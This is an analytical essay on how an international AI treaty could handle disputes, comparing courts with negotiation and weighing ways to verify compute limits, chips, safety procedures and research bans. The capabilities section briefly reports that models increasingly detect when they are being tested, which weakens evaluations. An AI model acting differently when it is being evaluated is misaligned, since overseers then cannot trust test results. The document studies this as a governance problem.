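*Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi 2011) reports that granting exceptions is never the best role for a court, and presents this as a finding against letting courts set aside clear obligations. The finding gives only weak support for rigid rules. In the model, a court that can make any exception it likes to a rule will decide exactly as it would if there were no rule. Leaving the rule out and letting the court fill the gap therefore produces the same results, and is better only because Maggi and Staiger assume that writing down the rule has a small cost.

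A court can do most of its good without hearing cases. Suppose unjustified protection is worth 10 to the importer, and a dispute would cost it 1. The importer will impose that protection only if the court would wrongly side with it more than one time in ten. If the court errs less often than that, the importer keeps to free trade and the exporter has nothing to complain about. An inaccurate court attracts more cases because importers and exporters both hope it will err in their favor, so Maggi warns against judging a court by how many cases it hears.

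This is less encouraging for AI, where the stakes could be much larger than the legal costs. If breaking the rule were worth 1,000 and a dispute still cost 1, the court would have to be wrong less than once in a thousand cases to deter a violation. The court has to be this accurate partly because a losing government in the model only has to change its policy. A real treaty could add a penalty for losing, which would let a less accurate court deter the same violation.

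Maggi and Staiger also ask whether a ruling should bind later cases. Precedent spares governments from fighting the same dispute twice, but gives them more reason to fight the first time. They find that precedent helps when the court is poorly informed, because the governments would be in court anyway, and does more harm than good when the court is well informed.

For an AI agreement, the model suggests that judges should fill gaps only where they can tell fairly reliably what would serve both states. Early on, judges would probably know little about, for example, whether a new training method should fall under an old limit. That favours precise terms and a court that only enforces them, at least at first. The states could widen the court's mandate later if its judgement proved good.

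But the model leaves out much of what makes AI disputes hard. Maggi and Staiger assume that governments automatically obey every clear term and every ruling. They also assume that the exporter can see the import policy, so neither government has anything to hide. And the governments can't compensate each other once a dispute has begun, so they have nothing to renegotiate. A treaty's designers can therefore use the model to help decide what a court should do, but not to judge whether a court would work better than negotiation or could catch a secret training run.

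### Protecting the side that falls behind

O'Keefe warns that if one party gains better alternatives after signing, the other may do badly when they renegotiate. A fixed rule can prevent this, up to a point.

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total to A and B. At signing, each would get 20 without a deal, so cooperation adds 60. If they bargain as equals, they split the 60 and get 50 each.

Then A's laboratories pull ahead, so that A could get 40 without a deal, while B would still get 20. Cooperation adds only 40 to that total, so if they renegotiate and split the gain equally, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If the original terms hold, each still gets 50. A would like more, but it has no reason to leave, because 50 is better than 40.

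If A's alternative rises to 60, A does better by leaving than by obeying, and no ruling on what the treaty requires will change that.

| What A would get without a deal | Fixed rule | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| 40 | A 50, B 50 | A 60, B 40 |
| 60 | A leaves: A 60, B 20 | A 70, B 30 |

So B prefers the fixed rule if A pulls moderately ahead. But a weaker state that insists on its rights can lose the agreement, as in the last row, where A walks out and B gets 20 instead of the 30 it would get by renegotiating.

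The fixed rule can also give the two sides less reason to race. If they expect to renegotiate, A gains 10 by raising its alternative from 20 to 40, so it has reason to spend up to 10 on getting ahead, and so does B. If they expect the original terms to hold, that spending gains them nothing. I think this is the best argument for fixed terms in an agreement meant to slow a race, but it holds only while neither side expects to raise its alternative above 50, the point at which it would do better by leaving.

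A penalty for leaving would extend the protection. If A's alternative is 60, A will stay if something lowers it by more than 10, such as sanctions from states that trust a tribunal's finding. O'Keefe suggests writing a penalty into the contract, so that the party with the advantage pays heavily if renegotiation fails. In the example, a payment of 20 from A to B would leave each with 40 if they reached no deal, so they would return to 50 each.

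Someone would have to collect the money from a state that had just withdrawn. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow beforehand, so that a state forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They consider this one of the more promising ways to make a commitment credible. But the power shift problem applies here too, because a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

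A might be able to leave the treaty without breaking it. Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Under such a clause, a judge could at most decide whether the events were extraordinary enough.

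Fixed terms do not always protect the weaker side either, because they preserve the bargain made at signing, whoever it favoured. O'Keefe cites colonial-era contracts so generous to foreign companies that newly independent governments saw renegotiating them as part of decolonisation. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If an agreement froze that lead as well as the size of training runs, China might see it much as those governments saw their contracts.

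### Who gains most

Smaller states have the clearest interest in outside judges. They have little to threaten or offer in a negotiation with a large power, as Jackson pointed out about trade, but they can argue before a tribunal about what the treaty says. In 2001, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled on American restrictions on lamb from New Zealand and Australia. Maggi and Staiger use the case to show how much can depend on the meaning of terms such as "serious injury" and "threat". Smaller states also have fewer satellites and spies, so an impartial finding would give them information that the United States and China may already have.

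A right to sue is worth little to a state that can't afford to use it. Maggi and Staiger note that high dispute costs can make the threat of a complaint not credible, and suggest that this may matter for small developing countries. If a case costs a country 3 and offers an even chance of winning 4, it won't sue, and its opponent knows that. In an AI dispute, much of the cost would come from gathering evidence, so an inspectorate that shared its findings with every party would reduce it. But even if suing were cheap, a court could only hold a large state to the terms that the small one managed to get at signing.

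The leading AI powers have less need of a judge and more to lose from an adverse ruling, but they could still benefit from having one. Either of them could fall behind and come to need one more. Patell and Guest argue that a rival that fears for its survival might attack before the lead becomes decisive, so a country that expects to stay ahead may also want its rivals to believe its promises. A court could make those promises more believable, though it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

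## The case for negotiated settlement

Most treaties do not provide for an outside judge. *The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman, 2002) surveyed 100 treaties registered with the United Nations and found that only 20 committed the parties in advance to accept an outsider's binding decision on disputes. Twelve of the 20 were investment treaties between two countries. Most military agreements have no such clause.

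Supporters of negotiated settlement have to show that states do better with no judge to turn to if talks fail. As Guzman points out, a state with a right to sue can still negotiate, and governments had settled between 35 and 40 percent of complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO) before a panel began work. Supporters make four claims: major powers won't let outsiders rule on their vital security, the parties can act on evidence they could never show a judge, they can trade and rewrite terms whereas a judge has to name a loser, and a clause requiring binding rulings can deter governments from signing.

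### Vital security

A government may refuse to submit a dispute to a judge if obeying an unfavorable ruling would harm it too much. Disputes over frontier AI pose a problem even before the ruling, because the judge needs sensitive evidence. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that checking compliance could mean showing outsiders a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how its developer trained it. A government may want to hide even the amount of compute used in training. Leicht accepts that verification is becoming technically possible, but doubts that governments so suspicious of each other will trust it.

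Soviet leaders feared that nuclear inspectors would spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would, Nikita Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with some cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Fearon (1998) quotes the exchange in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* to show why the two countries couldn't agree on inspections. But Khrushchev was worried about American inspectors, and neutral ones might have been easier to accept.

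Guzman thinks states avoid outside judges when the stakes are very high because a possible loss of reputation then hardly affects whether a state cheats, so a judge adds little. Guzman doesn't think fear of losing explains much, since a government can ignore a ruling that would be too harmful to obey. It would lose some reputation and perhaps face sanctions, but nobody could force it to comply.

Guzman's point that losing a case does a government limited harm might not hold for every AI agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a finding of violation could lead the Council to recommend military strikes. A government might reasonably fear a ruling that makes an attack on its data centres look lawful. That fear is much less reasonable for lesser questions, such as whether a government filed a report on time, so this argument supports keeping judges out of only some disputes.

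### Evidence that only the parties can use

B can confront A privately with what its spy has learned, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could raise suspicions in the consultative commissions under their arms treaties. B doesn't have to convince anyone else, because A has reason to comply as long as B can detect cheating and respond to it.

In Fearon's model, whether a party complies depends heavily on how long cheating takes to detect. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agreement will matter for 24 months, and complying is worth 5 a month to A, or 120 in total. Cheating is worth 15 a month until B notices and abandons the agreement too, after which A gets nothing more. If B takes three months to notice, cheating earns A only 45, so A complies, but if B takes twelve months, cheating earns 180, so A cheats. A tribunal wouldn't change these figures unless it sped up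 detection or added a penalty.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere worked in roughly this way. Each superpower could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing, and could resume its own tests in reply. Satellites later allowed the two sides to negotiate limits on missiles, even though the Soviet Union still refused to let American inspectors in.

Retaliation in kind is less attractive with AI. If the agreement exists because a certain kind of training is dangerous, B would be responding to A's dangerous training run with another one. B's retaliation might also come too late if A's run has already given A a large lead.

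Another weakness of private accusations is that B could be mistaken or bluffing. If B won't reveal its evidence, an innocent A can't rebut it and has no impartial body to clear its name. Other parties to the agreement may never hear about the dispute, even though their safety could depend on how it ends.

### Trading and repairing

A judge deciding whether a party broke a limit can mostly answer only yes or no, while the parties can negotiate other outcomes. Suppose party A is halfway through further training of a finished model when party B objects. A would lose 30 units of value by stopping, and B would lose 20 if the run continued. If a judge rules for B, A has to stop. In negotiations, A could finish the run and give B a concession worth 25 to it, such as extra inspections. If A also loses 25 by making the concession, both sides end up 5 better off than under the ruling.

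A and B could also make this deal while a case was pending, or even after the ruling. Guzman accepts that if negotiating were free and easy, states would always settle before a tribunal ruled. But governments find it awkward to pay each other off, and voters may see a compromise as surrender. A leader who loses a case can at least say the tribunal left no choice, so the losing state may find a ruling easier to accept than a compromise.

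The parties can also rewrite a term that has stopped making sense, and can commit themselves in advance to try. An AI agreement might require new talks whenever the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten. O'Keefe reproduces a list by the legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger of 19 duties that usually follow from such a clause in international contracts. The parties must, among other things:

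- keep to the rest of the agreement
- make a serious effort to agree, for an appropriate length of time
- share relevant information and take expert advice on difficult points
- make concrete proposals, give reasons for them and answer the other side's promptly
- avoid creating established facts while the talks continue, except in an emergency

The last of these would probably matter most for AI, because without it A could finish a disputed training run while its diplomats were still discussing whether to allow the run.

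A party can negotiate in good faith and still not reach agreement, as arbitrators accepted in a 1982 case between Kuwait and an American oil company. A party normally owes damages only if it acted in bad faith, for instance by deliberately obstructing the talks. German law is stricter and requires the parties to agree if their contract is clear enough about the aim and criteria for adjusting it. If talks fail and the contract doesn't send the dispute to an arbitrator, the contract may lapse or be suspended.

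How hard each side tries to reach a new agreement depends partly on what happens if talks fail. If the old limit would lapse, as it could under Finke's plan, a state whose laboratories have pulled ahead can stall, and if it would stay in force, whichever state prefers it can do the same. A duty of good faith is meant to prevent this, but most of the experience behind Berger's list comes from commercial and investment contracts, where an arbitrator can often decide whether a party negotiated in good faith. Two states that had refused any outside judge would have to settle that question by negotiation too.

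### The price of a binding clause

Guzman mainly argues that a binding clause creates a loss that both sides share. In the model, two states sign a treaty before they know how tempting it will be to break it. If the treaty lets either state go to a tribunal, a violator can expect an impartial body to name it publicly, which makes violations less likely. But some will still happen, and the violator then loses reputation without any gain to its partner. Money damages, by contrast, go from one state to the other.

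A simplified test shows the trade-off. It treats the two states as a pair and ignores any credit they earn for accepting the clause. The clause is worth having if

*rise in compliance × joint gain from compliance > remaining chance of violation × joint loss from a ruling.*

Suppose compliance is worth 100 to the pair, and a ruling against either of them leaves the pair 40 worse off. Without the clause, the chance of compliance is 80%.

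| Compliance with the clause | Benefit | Cost | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 40 = 4 | Yes |
| 82% | 2% × 100 = 2 | 18% × 40 = 7.2 | No |

The clause breaks even if it raises compliance to just under 86%.

Guzman expects binding clauses to be less common when the stakes are high, when the treaty has only two parties, when one party is more likely than the other to violate it, and when the tribunal makes mistakes. The number of parties matters because other governments learn from a ruling whom to distrust. Members of a large treaty get much of the benefit of that information, but when a treaty has only two parties, almost all of the benefit goes to outsiders. An agreement between the United States and China over frontier AI would have two parties and very high stakes, so Guzman's theory suggests it wouldn't have a binding clause.

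The theory is weaker as advice than as a prediction. High stakes make a clause less effective, but they can also make compliance more valuable. If compliance were worth 10,000 to the pair instead of 100, raising it from 80% to 82% would be worth 200, against a cost of 7.2. Anyone who thinks a violation could lead to catastrophe should therefore want the clause even if it raises compliance only slightly. Governments that think the danger is small, or that mainly value their lead, will value compliance less.

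How much the two states lose overall also depends on the penalty. If the loser paid compensation to the winner, the payment would deter violations without reducing their combined wealth, although the loser's reputation might still suffer. Guzman recommends compensation for this reason, but admits that states rarely pay it and cannot be forced to. The argument therefore applies mainly to tribunals that can only damage the loser's reputation.

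### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

A binding clause may also make the original negotiations harder. Fearon shows that patience can delay a deal, even though it helps states keep their promises. Earlier scholars of international cooperation had mostly argued that patient states find it easier to cooperate.

In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two possible agreements. Both would rather have either one than nothing, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, even though waiting hurts it. The longer the agreement will last, the more each state gains from getting its preferred version, so the longer it makes sense to wait. Governments that care about the distant future also mind a year's delay less.

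For example, suppose each state values the better agreement 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no deal. If both states discount future benefits by 10% a year, then in the slowest outcome the model allows, they have about a 63% chance of reaching agreement within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discount by 5%, the chance falls to about 39% and the average wait doubles to two years.

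Fearon uses the model to explain the arms race of the 1950s. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this gave it. By this reasoning, arms control could wait until the Soviet Union had to accept worse terms. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow could reason the same way.

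If a court will hold the parties to a compute limit for ten years, each has reason to fight over every detail. If they can revisit the limit next year, they can sign sooner and leave some of the argument for later. Fearon similarly suggests that states may find it harder to agree on an arrangement the "stronger" they expect it to be.

The model has limits, as Fearon says. It allows only two possible deals, and when states can split the difference in many ways, bargaining theory gives no clear answer about delay. A state that holds out too long in a negotiation among many also risks exclusion. That risk wouldn't put much pressure on the United States or China, since an agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

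Fearon's argument also counts against loose agreements. States that don't expect a deal to hold have no reason to bargain seriously over it, so they either don't negotiate or sign something vague. Governments may sign an agreement quickly because nobody expects it to change much.

### Mistakes or cheating

How much a treaty needs enforcement depends partly on why states break it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most violations are not deliberate attempts to gain an advantage. They happen because treaties are ambiguous, some governments lack the money or administrative capacity to carry them out, and social or economic conditions change. On this view, usually called the managerial school, the parties should treat a violation as a shared problem and respond by talking, giving technical and financial help, and making everyone's conduct easier to see. Sanctions are costly,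 and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. A treaty also needs only acceptable compliance, not perfect compliance.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but question what this proves. They imagine a school board member who concludes that cutting orchestra rehearsals did no harm, because her district's orchestras make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty requires its depth, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

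In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. As a treaty cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Fearon is not convinced that weak enforcement keeps treaties shallow. If it did, leaders would be frustrated at missing good deals and would be looking for ways to make them enforceable. In the 1950s, most American officials doubted they could verify an arms treaty, but they also thought the country would be safer building more weapons.

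For AI, both schools could be right about different obligations. A duty to report serious incidents is shallow, and a government might fail to meet it because a company never told the responsible ministry about one. In that case, help and consultation would do more good than punishment. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations is much deeper, because it would stop leading developers from doing something they already do. A government that broke it would more likely be seeking an advantage, and consultation probably wouldn't be enough.

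Whether to punish violations is a separate question from whether to have an outside judge. Chayes and Chayes include better dispute resolution among their remedies, while the punishment that Downs and colleagues want can come from the injured state without any court. States could therefore combine strict enforcement with negotiation. They would still have to tell mistakes from cheating, and the injured state is not well placed to judge the other state's motives.

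### Talking without commitments

Several people who follow US–China relations now recommend talks that do not aim for a binding agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange information that helps both.

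Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. Because nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, Sheehan also thinks it is more important for the two countries to get better at building it safely than to follow the same rules. They could share ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this sharing would also help a rival build better models, but Sheehan would accept sharing a technique that made those models, say, 25% safer and 2% more capable.

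The talks would also let officials judge whether their counterparts understand a risk. An American official can't simply trust a Chinese official's claim that Beijing takes the risk seriously, but can ask detailed questions to find out whether anyone has worked on it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the American and Chinese governments not to aim even for shared norms. They want technical experts to meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade. MacCarthy and Schonander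 prefer to follow the example of a joint statement later that year, in which Presidents Biden and Xi both said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, without making either country's restraint depend on the other's.

Others argue that contact now would make later cooperation easier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety methods with permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A history of engagement helped the United States share this technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of earlier engagement impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue with regular meetings, procedures for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, and consultations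 after each incident.

Daniel Castro also makes a commercial argument in China Daily, that a serious accident could lead other countries to impose sweeping restrictions and duplicate testing requirements on both American and Chinese developers. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises the argument that the two countries can run joint research, report incidents and test each other's defences without sharing any laws.

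These proposals give up one of the main advantages of negotiation, the ability to trade. Sheehan would walk away if China offered more safety work only in return for access to American chips, because a government that does such work as a reluctant concession won't do it well. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. Refusing to trade may be right for research and testing, which depend on people wanting to find problems. It is less convincing for a limit on training, since inspectors can count operations whatever a government's motives for accepting the limit.

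Parallel action is weakest where a country could gain a lead by taking a risk that falls partly on everyone else. Its own interests might then favour taking the risk, and learning more about the other country's safety work wouldn't change that. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines, including for AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both are asking for too much too soon. Sheehan admits that parallel action might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

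Leicht expects governments to make binding deals only after something has gone wrong, and expects those deals to be narrow. Until then, governments disagree about how important AI is, and one that changes its mind may reopen what its diplomats have agreed. The European Union's AI Act nearly failed for this reason, when AI became a prominent political issue partway through the drafting. Leicht therefore wants people to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. A dispute procedure would be a good one to prepare in advance, because leaders trying to end a crisis overnight are unlikely to spend much time on how to handle the next disagreement.

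## Whether a violation can be proved to an outsider

Supporters of negotiation say a state often can't show a judge its best evidence of cheating. How often this is true depends on the rule. An inspector inside a building can count the chips there, but it is much harder to prove that a few researchers somewhere have worked on a forbidden idea.

Most research on the subject covers how one government can become more confident that another is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) both study verification in this sense, which is the one used in arms control and is weaker than proof to an outsider. Whether a government could then prove a violation to a tribunal depends on whether its evidence came from something it can show, such as an inspector's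 report, or from a spy.

Researchers from China and the West have started to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The labels fit methods that others have worked out in more detail. Oversight includes inspections, audits and interviews, proof includes cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure includes controls built into chips or data centres. Shih and colleagues add that the methods vary in maturity, and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

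The table ranks five kinds of rule by how easily B could prove a breach, from easiest to hardest. It assumes that A lets inspectors into the sites and companies it declares.

| Rule | Main evidence | Who holds it | Secrets at risk | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and numbers | Physical counts, cameras, sales records | Chip makers, data centre owners, inspectors | Where military and company sites are, and how large | Inspectors could start now; remote checks need development |
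| Training compute | Records of chip use, reruns of declared work | Data centre owners | Code, training data, model weights | Small pilots |
| Safety procedures | Company records, evaluators' testimony | Developers, evaluators, regulators | Security weaknesses, unreleased models | Audits are familiar; outside evaluators inside AI companies are new |
| Model capabilities | Test results | Whoever can run the model | Weights, test questions | Tests can reveal an ability but can't rule one out |
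| Bans on research | Code, notes, witnesses | Researchers and their employers | Nearly everything a laboratory is working on | Interviews and whistleblowing are ready; most automated checks are not |

### Counting chips

AI chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

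Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, provided governments let them in. A chip's location could also be checked remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time the reply, which limits how far away it can be. The owner would reveal only a rough location and avoid a visit, but each chip would have to be identified using a secret key, which manufacturers would need to protect better than they do now. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to establish where chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for export controls but think the same methods could also help with international agreements.

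Chips that owners already have are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked just for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites alone therefore aren't enough to police the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, since 10,000 chips would reach it in about three days if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a fairly typical rate in training.

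The draft by Scher and colleagues partly deals with this by banning any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the same rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The rule also makes B's case much simpler, because B only has to show that the chips exist and that nobody is monitoring them, not what A was computing. But a university running harmless software on 20 unmonitored chips would also be in breach. Somebody still has to find the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the relevant sites get smaller, finding hidden ones is the first part of enforcement to fail.

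A has the opposite problem, because it can't easily prove that it has no hidden site. Harack and colleagues point out that knowing how many chips a country received at least limits how many could be missing. If sales records show that A received a million chips and inspectors have counted 980,000, A can have hidden at most 20,000, unless it has a secret factory. A tribunal could reasonably ask A to explain the gap, but it couldn't conclude from the gap alone that A had trained anything.

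### Measuring a training run

A limit on training compute requires evidence of what the chips did. Engineers estimate the compute with a simple formula:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because, for each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

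A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which is under a limit of 10^24. With 3 trillion tokens, the same model would use 1.26 × 10^24 operations and exceed the limit. It would reach the limit at about 2.4 trillion tokens.

B won't want to take A's word for the number of tokens. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of accounting that would let B check A's computing use. The data centre keeps a record of everything its chips have done, inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the record, and the operator then shows that too few hours remain unexplained for an illegal run. For example, 1,000 chips running for 90 days provide 2.16 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's top speed at a common level of precision, a run of 10^24 operations would take about 278,000 chip-hours,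 or 13% of the total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 87% of the hours to rule it out. Developers can also spread one run over several data centres, so inspectors need to account for chip-hours across the whole country as well as at each site.

Rerunning A's work means giving somebody A's code and data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two countries would build, inspect and guard together. While A's chips work, they or the network equipment around them would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix what the data were without revealing them. A would later send the data to the neutral site, where computers would check whether the data match the commitments and whether the work followed the rules. B would learn the result without seeing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University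 in Beijing, Dong similarly notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

If such a system worked, its results would be good evidence for a tribunal, because both parties could share them with the judges. A would probably respond to an unfavourable result by challenging the test software. The best protection would be for A and B to approve the software before any dispute, which would make the process close to expert determination.

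Verification doesn't work at scale yet. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data centre computing if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including rapid improvement in algorithms and large training runs spread over many small sites. New security features inside chips would take years to design and bring into wide use, whereas separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of development, though inspectors with enough physical access could often check compliance instead.

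Some of that development has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware firm, describes its own pilot system for rerunning work on a single rack of chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in sounding optimistic. Amodo also describes a testbed at a startup, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the failures as well as the successes. That should be better evidence than a supplier's demonstration, but both projects are tiny compared with a national stock of millions of chips.

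### When both sides accept the numbers

Parties can agree on the measurements and still dispute what the limit covers. Suppose inspectors confirm that A trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 operations. A then fine-tunes the model on another 500 billion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^23. The total is 1.05 × 10^24, so A has broken the limit only if the two figures count together. The MIRI draft avoids this question by setting a separate limit for later training, but a treaty with only one limit would need to define whether later training counts toward it.

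Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, is more awkward. Suppose an older model with 400 billion parameters wrote half of A's 2 trillion tokens. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion tokens cost 8 × 10^23 operations, nearly as much as the training run itself. The total then depends on what counts:

| What counts | Total operations | Under 10^24? |
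|---|---|---|
| The training run only | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training and fine-tuning | 1.05 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and all of the synthetic data | 1.64 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and a tenth of the synthetic data, because A used the same text for ten models | 9.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

A and B could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether there was a breach. An arbitrator could settle this, but only by making up a rule that the drafters should have written. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests other ways to restrict synthetic data, such as capping its share of the training data or specifying which models may produce it. Scher expects such restrictions to be hard to define, and methods for confirming which data went into a model aren't ready for use.

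### Safety procedures

An agreement could instead require developers to take certain precautions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible when the required precautions are specific. Company records can show whether a developer ran a named test before releasing a model, but honest experts might read the same records and disagree about whether its precautions were "reasonable".

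A duty to let outsiders in might be the easiest to check. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, with offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has said it will do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These evaluators could testify about what they saw, and if a company cancelled their badges, outsiders could find out without satellite surveillance. Scher cites a precedent from nuclear power, where American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every plant in the country since 1978.

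In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. In a dispute over a Chinese company's procedures, the Chinese government would therefore be both the main witness and the accused. Beijing could similarly object to evaluators whom American companies had invited in. An international agreement would probably need evaluators that both governments accept.

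### Model capabilities

Limits on what models can do address the danger more directly, and a breach of them is easier to prove than compliance. A tester who gets a model to break into a protected computer has proved that it can. A failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. This makes it hard for A to prove its innocence but helps B, which is claiming that the model can do something prohibited.

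But B needs access to the model. If A has released it, B can run the test, publish the result and invite the tribunal to repeat it. If A uses the model only internally, A decides who can test it and has to show that the tested model is the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could confirm this while hiding the weights from the testers and the test questions from A. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

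The tests are a bigger weakness. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Scher notes that evaluators lack methods that remain reliable when this happens. *Position* (2026), which examines rules from the European Union, the United States, Asia and elsewhere, argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. A good result would therefore be poor evidence that A had kept to a limit. Scher also considers treating an unexplained jump in ability as a sign of forbidden research, but thinks it could only justify further investigation, since researchers can't yet predict well how much a given amount of compute and data should improve a model.

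Violations of the rules that are easiest to agree on may not be the easiest to prove. The Los Angeles Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible agreement between the United States and its adversaries. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. But proving that a government had used AI in a weapons programme would be much harder than counting its chips, because the evidence would be inside one of the country's most secret sites.

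### Bans on research

Some people want to restrict research too, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Limits on research are the hardest kind of rule to enforce through a court. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Larger experiments are easier to find, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

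Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers are easier to use before a tribunal, because one who has left the country can give evidence and answer questions, while B will usually want to keep its spies hidden. Governments can also encourage witnesses by paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The number of people who could advance frontier AI is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so inspectors could interview a fair proportion of them.

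Two of the other mechanisms would also help an outside judge. Researchers in sensitive fields could be required to register their plans in advance, so that an unregistered project would itself be a breach and A could hardly call it a misunderstanding. International inspectors could search offices and computers with a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had helped choose. The judge would then be needed to gather the evidence as well as to weigh it.

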